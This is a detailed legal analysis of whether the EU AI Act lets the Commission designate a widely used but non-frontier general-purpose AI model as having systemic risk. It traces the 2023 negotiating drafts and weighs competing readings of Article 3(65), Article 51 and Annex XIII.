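# Market reach without frontier capability as grounds for systemic-risk designation under the EU AI Act

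## Where does reach appear in the AI Act's rules on systemic risk?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications. Chapter V concerns the general-purpose models on which many such products run. All providers of these models have some basic duties, mainly to document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a smaller class, have further duties.

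Most models that the Act classifies as having systemic risk qualify because they are about as capable as the best models. The Act also refers in several places to a model's reach, which it does not define but which roughly means how widely people and businesses in the Union use the model. Whether a popular but not especially advanced model could qualify because of its reach depends on the wording of a few provisions that are not entirely consistent.

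### General-purpose models and high-impact capabilities

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. The definition excludes models used for research or prototyping before they come to market. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. In its guidance for providers, the Commission uses the rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total used in training is a rough measure of the resources that went into a model. The guidance is not binding, and a model can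 be general-purpose without meeting these criteria or meet them without being general-purpose.

The provider of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. The model is distinct from the systems built on it. Someone who types a question into a chatbot is using a system, which may come from a different company than the underlying model. This distinction makes reach harder to determine, because the Act attaches reach to models while most people use only systems.

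High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown (point 64). This standard rises whenever someone releases a better model, so a model that met it in 2024 may fall well short in 2026. A model that falls short is usually called "below the frontier".

### Two routes into the class

A model can enter the systemic-risk class through its capabilities or by a decision of the European Commission. The Commission's *Article 51* page gives the text of both routes, in a version consolidated as of 27 July 2026.

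The capability route, Article 51(1)(a), covers any model that has high-impact capabilities, as judged by suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have such capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. That threshold is a hundred times the European Commission's marker for a general-purpose model. In its early 2025 Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the Commission put the cost of a training run of that size at tens of millions of euros.

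Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider whose model meets the capability condition must notify the Commission within two weeks. With the notification, the provider may argue that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, it may argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities after all.

The compute presumption uses a fixed threshold, but the capability standard behind it rises as the most advanced models improve. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations may lag far behind the best and still be classified as having systemic risk until its provider persuades the Commission to remove the classification. The question about reach therefore matters mostly for models trained with less compute, and in principle for models whose providers have rebutted the presumption.

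The designation route, Article 51(1)(b), needs a decision. The Commission may act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Taking the criteria in Annex XIII into account, it must find that the model's capabilities or its impact are "equivalent to those set out in point (a)". Article 52(4) repeats the power in slightly different terms: the Commission may designate a model "as presenting systemic risks" on the basis of those criteria. The annex in the EU AI Act has seven of them:

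- (a) the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data, measured for instance in tokens (words or pieces of words);
- (c) the compute used in training, or stand-ins for it such as estimated cost, time or energy;
- (d) the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each;
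- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of what the model can do, including how well it takes on new tasks, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use;
- (f) whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

Points (a) to (e) of Annex XIII concern the model's size, the data and compute used to train it, and its capabilities; only (f) and (g) concern its users. Point (f) covers high impact on the internal market due to reach, which is presumed once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Point (g) covers the number of registered end-users, but it sets no threshold and does not limit the count to people in the Union.

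The reach presumption is much weaker than the compute presumption, although the two look alike. A model above 10^25 operations is presumed to meet the whole condition in Article 51(1)(a), and its provider must notify the Commission. A model with 10,000 business users meets one of seven criteria, which does not by itself require its provider to notify. The Commission must still judge whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model in point (a), and then decide whether to use its discretionary power to designate the model.

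However a model enters the class, Article 55 obliges its provider to evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing, which means trying to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, they include fines of up to 3% of a provider's global annual turnover and the power to have a model withdrawn or recalled.

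### The text now in force

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act but left its provisions on systemic risk unchanged. It took effect on 27 July 2026, postponing the rules for high-risk systems, adding prohibitions and giving the AI Office new powers over certain AI systems. In Article 3, it rewrote the definition of a safety component and added two definitions of company size, but did not change points 63 to 65. In Chapter V, it changed only Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The only existing annexes it amended were I and VIII, and it added Annex XIV. Articles 51 and 52, Annex XIII and the recitals in the preamble, which give the reasons for the rules, therefore still read as the legislators adopted them in 2024.

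The Commission could still change the numbers without another amending law. Article 51(3) requires it to update the compute threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and Article 52(4) allows it to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII, which would include the figure of 10,000. It would make these changes by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that enters into force only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects. The European Union restated both powers in the 2026 regulation. They last for five years from 1 August 2024 and are extended automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension.

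### The four references to reach

Reach appears in the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), in points (f) and (g) of Annex XIII, and in recitals 110 and 111. Point (g) does not use the word but covers the number of end-users. The definition matters most because it determines what "systemic risks" means when the Commission designates a model "as presenting systemic risks" under Article 52(4).

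The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk begins with "a risk", which point 2 of the same article defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The rest of the definition narrows down which risks count.

- "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". This comes first and qualifies the risk itself. High-impact capabilities is a defined term, so on its face the phrase covers only risks tied to what models at the frontier can do.
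- "having a significant impact on the Union market". The risk also has to matter for the market of the Union. The legislators gave no measure of "significant", and they did not reuse the phrase in Annex XIII, where the words are "high impact" and "internal market".
- "due to their reach". This is one of two possible causes of the market impact. The plural "their" cannot refer back to "a risk", which is singular, and most naturally refers to the models.
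- "or due to actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". This is the other possible cause. The effects in question are those on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the provider of the model through the companies that build on it to the people who use their products. The grammar leaves open whether it is the risk or the negative effects that must be able to spread in this way.

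Because of the word "or" in the middle of the sentence, the text does not require negative effects on health, security or the other listed interests when the market impact comes from reach. Some prospect of harm is still necessary, because without it there is no "risk" in the sense of point 2. But reach and negative effects are alternatives only as sources of the market impact. The words about high-impact capabilities come before both and appear to apply to both.

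Recital 110 is less exacting. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach", and lists many other influences, including a model's reliability, fairness, autonomy, access to tools and how its provider releases it. The examples of harm range from help with biological weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy, and the later ones do not obviously require a frontier model. However, the sentence about reach only describes what increases systemic risk, and does not establish that wide use is enough to classify a model as having systemic risk.

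Under recital 111, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Reach is therefore an alternative to capability. The recital adds that the thresholds for high-impact capabilities could take account of how many users a model may affect, and that the Commission should base a designation on an overall assessment of criteria that include the number of business users and end-users. Yet the sentence that makes reach an alternative opens with the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", and it is hard to see how the alternative follows from that premise.

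### The difficulty

In outline, the definition in Article 3(65) requires capability together with either reach or negative effects, whereas recital 111 requires only capability or reach. A model with market reach but without frontier capability would therefore meet the recital's test but not the article's.

Suppose a company offers a cheap, dependable language model, trained with 10^24 operations and plainly weaker than the best, to 50,000 registered business users across the Union. The model does not meet Article 51(1)(a), and the compute presumption does not apply. But it has five times the number of business users specified in point (f) of Annex XIII, so the Commission must presume that it has a high impact on the internal market. That seems enough to establish systemic risk under recital 111, but not under Article 3(65), which requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities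 that this model lacks.

Article 51(1)(b) does not obviously settle the question. It has its own "or", since the Commission may find equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, and this seems to leave room for a model whose impact comes from its users. But the impact has to be equivalent to one "set out in point (a)", and point (a) mentions only capabilities. Recital 111 instead refers to the capabilities or impact "captured by the set threshold", which at least points to real models above 10^25 operations whose impact someone could measure.

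In its 2025 questions and answers, the European Commission accepted that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks, for example through their reach. That document is an explanation for the public, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A recital cannot override an article, but courts do use recitals to choose between readings that an article allows. The case for designating a model because of its reach, without frontier capability, therefore depends largely on whether Article 3(65), read together with Article 51(1)(b), allows more than one reading.

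## Why is reach in the Act, and why is it not a test of its own?

Reach entered the AI Act in the autumn of 2023, near the end of the trilogues, the closed negotiations in which the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on the text of a law. In a draft of 28 November, reach was a separate ground for classifying a model, equal in status to capability, but eight days later it was one item in an annex. Neither the drafts nor the Council's notes on the negotiations explain why this changed.

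The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 covered AI systems and their uses. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early legal analysis of the final deal, the Council's negotiating position of December 2022 added rules for general-purpose systems, but only to address high-risk uses. In June 2023, Parliament wanted duties for every foundation model, then the usual name for what the Act calls a general-purpose AI model. Neither the Council nor Parliament had proposed to sort models by size or popularity.

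### The October tier for systems used at scale

Spain held the Presidency of the Council in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for the member states. The Presidency outlined a three-tier compromise in a note of 17 October to the member states' ambassadors, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023). All providers of foundation models would have to document and evaluate their models. Providers of "very capable" foundation models, which the Presidency suggested identifying by training compute, would also have to get outside testers to try to make the model misbehave, and set up a system for assessing and reducing risks. Providers of general-purpose AI systems "used at scale" would have the same testing and risk-assessment duties.

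The Presidency justified this last tier in one sentence, saying that such systems may bring higher risks because so many people adopt them, but it did not list those risks. A system would count as used at scale if it had 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end-users, "as appropriate". Both figures were in square brackets, which mark wording still open to negotiation. A provider above the threshold could ask for an exemption by showing that its system did not pose the specific risks of wide adoption. The Presidency also considered extending the duties to smaller systems if they posed risks that model-level measures could not adequately address.

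This tier did not depend on capability. A chatbot with 50 million registered users would have qualified even if it ran on a mediocre model. The duties would have fallen on the chatbot's provider, which might not be the company that trained the model. The Presidency admitted that it still had to work out how risk management at the two levels would fit together.

The Presidency also suggested counting the high-risk applications that other companies had built on a foundation model, as a possible extra measure of whether the model was "very capable". This number measures impact rather than capability, and it does not appear in the later drafts.

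### The figure of 10,000

The Presidency gave no source for either number. Both match thresholds in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on "gatekeepers", which are large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. Under Article 3 of that law, a platform service is presumed to be an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly active end-users and at least 10,000 yearly active business users in the Union. The Digital Services Act also uses 45 million, as the size at which an online platform becomes "very large", but only the Digital Markets Act pairs that figure with 10,000 business users.

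The later drafts almost certainly borrow from the Digital Markets Act. They describe reach as a "significant impact on the internal market", which is also that law's first condition for being a gatekeeper. Under both, a company that crosses a threshold must notify the Commission and may argue in its notification that it is an exception. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* also traces this right of rebuttal to the Digital Markets Act.

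The figures had a different function in the Digital Markets Act. That law requires enough of both kinds of users for a platform to count as a gateway, whereas either kind would have been enough in the October note. It uses turnover or market value to establish a company's significant impact on the internal market, and user numbers to establish that businesses depend on the platform to reach their customers. Its aim is to keep digital markets open and fair. None of the Council's notes or drafts links 10,000 business users to any level of danger from an AI model, so the number is best understood as a ready-made marker of commercial importance.

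In the October note, the Presidency also added "(i.e. developers)" after "registered business users", a gloss that later versions lack. This suggests that it meant companies that build products on a system, not every firm whose staff use a chatbot. The choice between these two readings makes a large difference to any count of business users.

### Supporters and opponents

Smaller technology firms favoured counting users. In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, a statement from just before the final trilogue, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance asked for "very large" foundation models to be defined by three complementary thresholds: computing power, end-users and business users. It named the Digital Markets Act as the example to follow. It argued that large providers would otherwise push compliance work onto the small companies that build on their models,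 while rules for every provider would hold back new European models. Its president, Oliver Grün, wanted the law to cover base models only if they dominate the market. On this view, reach matters as a sign of market power, whether or not a popular model is dangerous.

Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models also suggested counting users, but for a different reason. In a proposal of 1 December 2023, they argued that governments should base their scrutiny on impact, and that a model should enter the stricter tier once it had demonstrably affected society. They suggested estimating impact with measures such as the number of paying customers, the number of applications built on the model, the total number of users across those applications and the number of queries. Measures unrelated to impact would be a fallback if no satisfactory measure of impact was ready in time.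 The researchers proposed no threshold, and wanted the AI Office to set one and be able to change it quickly. They conceded that the number of paying customers was the only measure on their list that every provider should know directly.

Google wanted the "at scale" tier removed. In its October 2023 paper for the negotiators, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, the company argued that the tier would overlap with the one for very capable models, that nobody had identified a specific risk from general-purpose systems at scale, and that user numbers are a poor measure of risk. It also objected that the number of users changes over time and is known only after release, and that it is unclear how anyone would count the users of a model that runs inside many other companies' products. Google was just as opposed to thresholds for compute and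 training data. If there had to be an extra tier, it wanted models assigned to it based on performance tests.

European model developers also objected to fixed numbers, though mainly to the compute threshold. *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement by the European AI Forum and the AI companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, accepted tiers but rejected specific metrics as impractical and inflexible. It proposed distinguishing open models from closed ones instead. Providers that published their models and risk documentation would have had no further duties, however many users they had.

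Governments were also divided over whether to have tiers at all. The trilogue of 24 October ended without agreement on foundation models, and six technical meetings with Parliament followed, as the Council of the European Union recorded in a note of 24 November. By mid-November several member states, including France and Germany, opposed the tiered approach, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reports that the three countries instead wanted rules for general-purpose systems and their uses, with only a code of conduct for the underlying models. The Commission then proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU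 AI Act at Risk*.

### November: reach as a separate test

On 28 November the Presidency sent the ambassadors a full draft of the rules on general-purpose models. The Council of the European Union (2023) issued it as document 16097/23, under the same title as the October note. The tier for systems used at scale was gone. The duties now fell on providers of models, and reach had moved with them. Under Article A(1), a model would have systemic risk in any of three cases:

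- (a) it has high-impact capabilities;
- (b) its reach gives it "a significant impact on the internal market";
- (c) the AI Office decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of points (a) and (b).

Points (a) and (b) each had a presumption. The one for capabilities applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the adopted Act. The one for reach, in Article A(3), applied to models available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The alternative of 45 million end-users was gone. In its cover note, the Presidency described the two presumptions as "quantitative thresholds" for classifying models.

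Reach would therefore have worked as compute does now. A provider that signed up its ten-thousandth business user would have had two weeks to notify the Commission under Article B(1). It could have argued that its model, exceptionally, posed no systemic risk. Unless it persuaded the Commission, the model would have stayed in the systemic-risk class, with the same duties as a frontier model. The Commission would not have needed to weigh any other criteria. The Annex YY criteria for individual designations covered parameters or data, training cost and performance benchmarks, but not users.

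But the definitions in the same draft did not mention reach. The Presidency defined a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk as one "with high impact capabilities", and systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities. A popular model without such capabilities would therefore have been in the class under Article A(1)(b) but outside it under Article 3. A further sentence, in square brackets, might have resolved the conflict by having Article A determine which models belong to the class, but the negotiators had not settled on it.

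The conflict could have affected classification, because a provider could escape it by showing that its model presented no systemic risk. Since the draft tied systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, the provider of a weak but popular model could easily have argued that its model lacked the capabilities required for such a risk. This is an inference from the wording, and nobody raises the point in the published documents. But it means that the Act's tension between reach and a capability-based definition existed before the decision to drop reach as a separate test.

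When the ambassadors discussed the draft on 1 December, France, Germany and Italy still did not support the Presidency's approach, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. The ambassadors nevertheless gave the Presidency a revised mandate for the final trilogue. That mandate included the compute figure of 10^26, so it probably included the test for reach as well.

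### December: reach in the annex

The final trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December. The compromise text of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, which the think tank Open Future published, leaves high-impact capabilities and a decision of the AI Office as the only two routes in Article A(1). The test for reach and its presumption move from the article to Annex YY, where they are among the criteria for individual decisions.

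The new item in the annex is still worded as a test. The items around it are noun phrases, such as "number of parameters of the model", but this one begins "it has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach". That repeats the November Article A(1)(b), with "high" in place of "significant". The presumption at 10,000 business users follows in square brackets, but the closing bracket is missing, and the item is numbered 4 in a list otherwise lettered a to f. Evidently the drafters moved an existing provision and had not yet agreed whether to keep its presumption. They also added registered end-users as a criterion, without a threshold.

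They did not update the provisions that referred to the old test. The AI Office could still designate a model whose capabilities or impact were "equivalent to those of points a) and b)", but point (b) was now the power to designate, so the standard for using the power, taken literally, referred back to the power itself. Providers also still had to notify the Commission when a model met point (a) or (b), so they would have had to notify it of the AI Office's own decisions.

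The December wording also included reach in the definition of systemic risk for the first time, as an additional requirement. The risk had to be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach, "and" come with actual or foreseeable negative effects on health, safety or the other listed interests. Wide use could therefore not replace capability, as it could have done under the November wording. The December wording also dropped the separate, capability-only definition of a model with systemic risk, and a new recital stated that systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach.

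At the same time, the training-compute threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25, so more models would be classified automatically. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), posted on 7 December, relays a report by the news site Euractiv of the same arrangement, in which models would be classified automatically by compute or individually under criteria in a new annex, including the number of business users.

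The definition changed once more before adoption, from "and" to "or". In the text that Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024 (Council of the European Union, 2024), the market impact may be due to the models' reach "or due to" negative effects. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, written after the December deal, still quotes the earlier version.

| | Draft of 28 November 2023 | Compromise text of 6 December 2023 | Adopted Act |
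|---|---|---|---|
| Reach as a test of its own | Yes, in Article A(1)(b) | No | No |
| 10,000 registered business users | Presumption in Article A(3), enough to classify a model unless its provider rebuts it | Presumption in Annex YY, in square brackets | Presumption in Annex XIII, point (f), as part of one criterion among seven |
| Registered end-users | Not mentioned | Criterion in Annex YY, without a number | Criterion in Annex XIII, point (g), without a number |
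| Compute presumption | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^25 operations |
| Duty to notify within two weeks | For high-impact capabilities or reach | For "points (a) or (b)", although (b) is now the AI Office's decision | For high-impact capabilities only |
| Standard for designation | Capabilities or impact equivalent to points (a) and (b), meaning capability and reach | Same words, although (b) no longer concerns reach | Capabilities or impact equivalent to point (a), meaning capability |
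| Definition of systemic risk | Specific to high-impact capabilities, with potential for serious harm; no mention of reach | Specific to high-impact capabilities, with market impact due to reach **and** with negative effects | Specific to high-impact capabilities, with market impact due to reach **or** due to negative effects |

The drafters only partly repaired the cross-references. In the adopted Act, the standard for designation refers to point (a) alone. It still contains the words "or an impact", but the drafters removed the November test for reach, which had given those words a clear meaning.

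### Possible reasons for the change

The fullest official account of the deal is a note of 26 January 2024, in which the Council of the European Union (2024) presented the final text to the ambassadors. The Presidency recorded the compute threshold of 10^25 as a compromise, higher than Parliament had first wanted and lower than the Council's mandate. On reach, it reported only that business users are among the criteria for designation. It did not mention that reach had been a separate test two months earlier, or explain why that test was dropped. It also wrote that classification "will initially depend on the capability", and treated both the compute threshold and individual designation as forms of classification by capability.

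Any explanation is therefore a guess from circumstances. The negotiators may have wanted to remove the contradiction between the test for reach and the definitions. That would explain why they rewrote the definition of systemic risk at the same time, although the broken cross-references suggest haste more than careful editing.

Another possibility is that the negotiators wanted fewer models in the class. Three large member states opposed binding rules for foundation models, and 10,000 business users is not a high number for a company that sells access to a model across the Union. An automatic test at that level could have covered mid-sized European providers whose models were far from the frontier. But a general wish for lighter rules does not explain the lower compute threshold, which brought more models in. The negotiators may have agreed to widen the capability test in exchange for dropping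 the reach test, since both changes appear in the same text, but no document mentions such a bargain.

Industry pressure is a weaker explanation. Google had asked the negotiators to reject both user numbers and compute thresholds. They stopped using user numbers as an automatic trigger, but they made compute the only one. Google's practical objection about counting users may have carried more weight than its general one, because a threshold that obliges a provider to notify within two weeks needs a reliable count, while a rough count is enough for a criterion that the Commission weighs along with others. In October the Presidency had itself written that counting was simple for systems offered through an API (an interface that lets other software use a system over the internet), but that a method was still needed for systems distributed as a software library.

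The change from "and" to "or" is also unexplained, though the dates narrow the possibilities. After the political agreement, the institutions did further technical work in January 2024 to align the recitals with the articles. Recital 111, which makes reach an alternative to capability, has no counterpart in the December text, and it words the two alternatives almost exactly as points (a) and (b) of the November draft did. Either someone reused the old wording without noticing that the test behind it had been removed, or the negotiators meant to keep reach as an alternative to capability after taking it out of the automatic rules. The "or" in the definition fits the second explanation slightly better, because it also loosens the December text, which required both reach and negative effects. But every version contains the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", including the November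 one, in which reach was a test of its own.

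## Can a model be designated for its reach alone?

The Commission cannot designate a model by considering only its number of users. Under Annex XIII, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* page, the Commission "shall take into account" the listed criteria, and recital 111 describes the decision as an overall assessment of them. It is unclear whether the Commission, after considering all seven criteria, could designate a model that stands out only for its reach.

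The question has three possible answers. The broadest is yes, because Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission rely on a model's impact as an alternative to its capabilities, and wide use is a kind of impact. The narrowest is no, because Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, so reach can make such a risk worse but cannot replace the capabilities. The intermediate answer is that reach can be decisive for a model somewhat below the frontier, but not for one far below it.

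### Arguments that reach is enough

Under Article 51(1), a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it meets "any of the following conditions". Point (b) requires the Commission to find equivalent capabilities "or an impact". The words "or an impact" would add nothing if only models with frontier capabilities could have the necessary impact. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk but does not list the models that belong to the class. A supporter of the broad answer can therefore argue that a finding of equivalent impact is enough to classify the model.

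Two other provisions support this argument. Reach is the only criterion in Annex XIII that comes with a presumption, and it would be odd to write one for a criterion that could never affect the outcome. Under Article 52(5), if a provider requests it and gives new reasons, the European Commission may reassess whether a designated model still presents systemic risks "on the basis of the criteria set out in Annex XIII". This suggests that the annex, including its two points about users, is itself the measure of systemic risk for designated models.

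The European Commission also accepts that a single factor can outweigh the others. It writes in the FAQ on its AI Act Service Desk that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in its designation. But both factors belong to point (e), which concerns what a model can do, so it does not follow that the number of users can be decisive too.

The most direct support comes from *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a 2025 external study by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They consider it "legally feasible" to take reach into account when deciding whether a model has systemic risk, citing recitals 110 and 111, Annex XIII and Article 3(65). They add that a model can pose the risks that come with wide use without being highly capable.

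However, the study proposes reach as only one criterion among others, so the Commission would classify a model partly because of its reach. It quotes the definition in Article 3(65) but does not discuss the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which are the main obstacle to designation based on reach. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

### The puzzle of "an impact equivalent"

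Point (a) of Article 51(1) sets out capabilities but no impact, so point (b) does not state what the Commission should compare a model's impact with.

One solution is to infer the required impact from the term "high-impact capabilities". A weaker model would then qualify if it had, by other means, the kind of effects that make frontier capabilities "high-impact". But Article 3(64) defines the term only by comparison with the most advanced models. A newly trained model that nobody uses yet can have high-impact capabilities, so the definition provides no level of impact for another model to match.

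Under Recital 111, the benchmark is the impact of actual models above the compute threshold, but some of those models have far more users than others. A popular weaker model would easily match the impact of a little-used model above the threshold, but almost no weaker model would match that of the most popular frontier model. The legislators did not say which comparison the Commission should make.

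In the FAQ on its guidelines, the European Commission avoids the problem by paraphrasing the article to say that a model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to "those of the most advanced models". This is a sensible reading, but the Commission must still choose a model for comparison and a way to measure impact.

The words "or an impact" date from the draft of November 2023, in which reach was a separate test. The negotiators later removed that test, but they probably did not leave these words in by oversight. Before adoption, someone corrected the same phrase, replacing "points (a) and (b)" with "point (a)", and kept "or an impact". The words also appear in the opening of Annex XIII, so the drafters would have had to overlook them in both places.

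The negotiating history is less helpful on what the current text means. The negotiators may have removed the separate test because they rejected reach as a sufficient ground, in which case the Commission should not bring it back through designation. Or they may have objected only to automatic classification, and been content for the Commission to designate models for their reach case by case.

### What the reach presumption establishes

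The reach presumption covers only a model's impact on the internal market. The Commission may not presume that the model presents a systemic risk, or that it is harmful at all. The Commission must still take several steps before it can designate the model, at least if it must satisfy the definition of systemic risk.

| Element | Do 10,000 business users establish it? |
|---|---|
| High impact on the internal market due to reach (Annex XIII, point (f)) | Yes, by presumption |
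| Significant impact on the Union market (Article 3(65)) | Very probably, although the wording differs |
| Impact equivalent to that in point (a) (Article 51(1)(b)) | No; the Commission must make the comparison |
| A risk, meaning a probability of harm combined with its severity (Article 3(2)) | No; the number of users affects how far a harm could spread, but does not show that there is one |
| A link between the risk and high-impact capabilities (Article 3(65)) | No |
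| Potential to spread at scale across the value chain (Article 3(65)) | Partly; companies that build products on the model could pass its faults on to their customers |

Even the meaning of market impact is uncertain. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "Union market". The term could cover only economic and commercial interests, which would fit the Act's legal basis in the EU's power to harmonise the internal market, or it could mean a market that EU law has shaped and that includes fundamental rights. The paper favours the broader meaning because the Act's definition of systemic risk names negative effects on fundamental rights as a possible cause of market impact, but it acknowledges that this wording is not conclusive.

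The choice of reading hardly matters for a model with many business users, because its commercial importance is clear. It matters more for a chatbot used by millions of consumers but few businesses. On the economic reading, the chatbot might have little impact on the market even if it strongly influenced its users' beliefs.

### Arguments that capability is indispensable

On a narrow reading, the Commission cannot designate a model for its reach alone. Article 52(4) lets it designate a model "as presenting systemic risks", so it must identify a risk that fits the Act's definition of systemic risk. That definition covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities.

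Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classification. They accept that Article 51(1) seems at first to make such capabilities enough, but they conclude from the structure and purpose of the rules that the model must also present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they argue, a very advanced model would be classified as a systemic-risk model even if near-perfect guardrails prevented it from causing harm.

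That example is doubtful. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider cannot use safeguards to get its model out of the class, because the model still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. But the argument does not depend on the example. Article 52(2) allows the provider of a frontier model to avoid classification by showing that the model presents no systemic risk. It would be strange to require systemic risk for models classified by their capabilities but not for those designated for their reach.

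The duties that follow from designation also favour the narrow answer. Article 55 obliges the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which by definition are specific to high-impact capabilities. If the Commission designated a popular model with no such risks, the provider would have to look for risks its model does not present, and could reasonably reply that it had nothing to mitigate. The legislators can hardly have wanted a designation with so little effect.

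The narrow answer also has a serious weakness, because it leaves almost no use for Article 51(1)(b). A model with high-impact capabilities is already in the class under point (a). If its provider fails to notify the Commission, the last sentence of Article 52(1) already allows the Commission to designate it. A separate power to designate models with an equivalent impact makes sense only if some of them lack high-impact capabilities. The same goes for points (f) and (g) of Annex XIII, since the Commission does not need to know how many users a model has to judge whether it is among the most advanced.

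### Three readings of "specific"

How many risks the definition excludes depends on the word "specific". Hacker and colleagues describe three ways to read it:

- **As referring to a category of risk.** A type of risk, such as help with cyberattacks or disinformation campaigns, would count only if less advanced models did not present it at all.
- **As referring to a level of risk.** Less advanced models may present the same type of risk, but it would count if its probability and severity, taken together, were significantly higher in the most advanced models.
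- **As referring to capabilities that advanced models have but share with others.** A risk would count if it came from something the most advanced models can do, such as writing text or generating images, even if weaker models can do it too.

Under the category reading, almost any type of risk would fall outside the definition once a less capable model presented it to some degree. Older models can already help with cyberattacks and produce disinformation, so neither would count as a systemic risk, although recital 110 mentions both.

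Under the shared-capabilities reading, by contrast, a popular model far below the frontier could satisfy the definition. Nearly every language model can write text, so false statements and discriminatory answers could be systemic risks whichever model produced them. Hacker and colleagues would like the law to allow this, but reject it as a reading of the current text. They note that the Code of Practice lists narrower capabilities, such as those for offensive cyber operations, and that the Commission's guidelines assume high-impact capabilities belong to the most advanced models. Article 51 also links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if the term covered the ordinary ability to produce text.

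The point about Article 51 is the strongest, because neither the Code nor the guidelines can change the meaning of the Act. Article 3(64) also supports it, since it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Being able to write text is not enough to meet that definition.

That leaves the reading based on the level of risk, which Hacker and colleagues conclude "prevails". It fits the Act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity. It also fits recital 110, where systemic risks "increase with model capabilities", which suggests that they are a matter of degree. In their example, an older model may give an attacker some help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but if frontier models give significantly more, the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Their conclusion is more persuasive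 because it goes against their own policy preference.

Whether a widely used older or smaller model poses a systemic risk depends on how much the risk grows with capability. If the most advanced models present roughly the same risk as weaker ones, it does not count as systemic, even if it is high in absolute terms. For example, a model might reinforce gender stereotypes when people ask it to write stories. Tens of millions of users would make this a larger social problem, but if frontier models do it just as often, the harm is not specific to high-impact capabilities. A risk that falls as models improve is even further from the definition. If better models make fewer factual errors, for instance, the danger of widespread errors is greatest with popular weak models, so the definition excludes it.

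This creates a problem for Röttger and colleagues, who propose counting users mainly because of biases, which can appear in any reasonably capable language model. That is a good argument for regulating widely used models, but it also makes these biases hard to describe as specific to high-impact capabilities. On the level-of-risk reading, the harms that most clearly depend on reach are among those the definition is least likely to cover.

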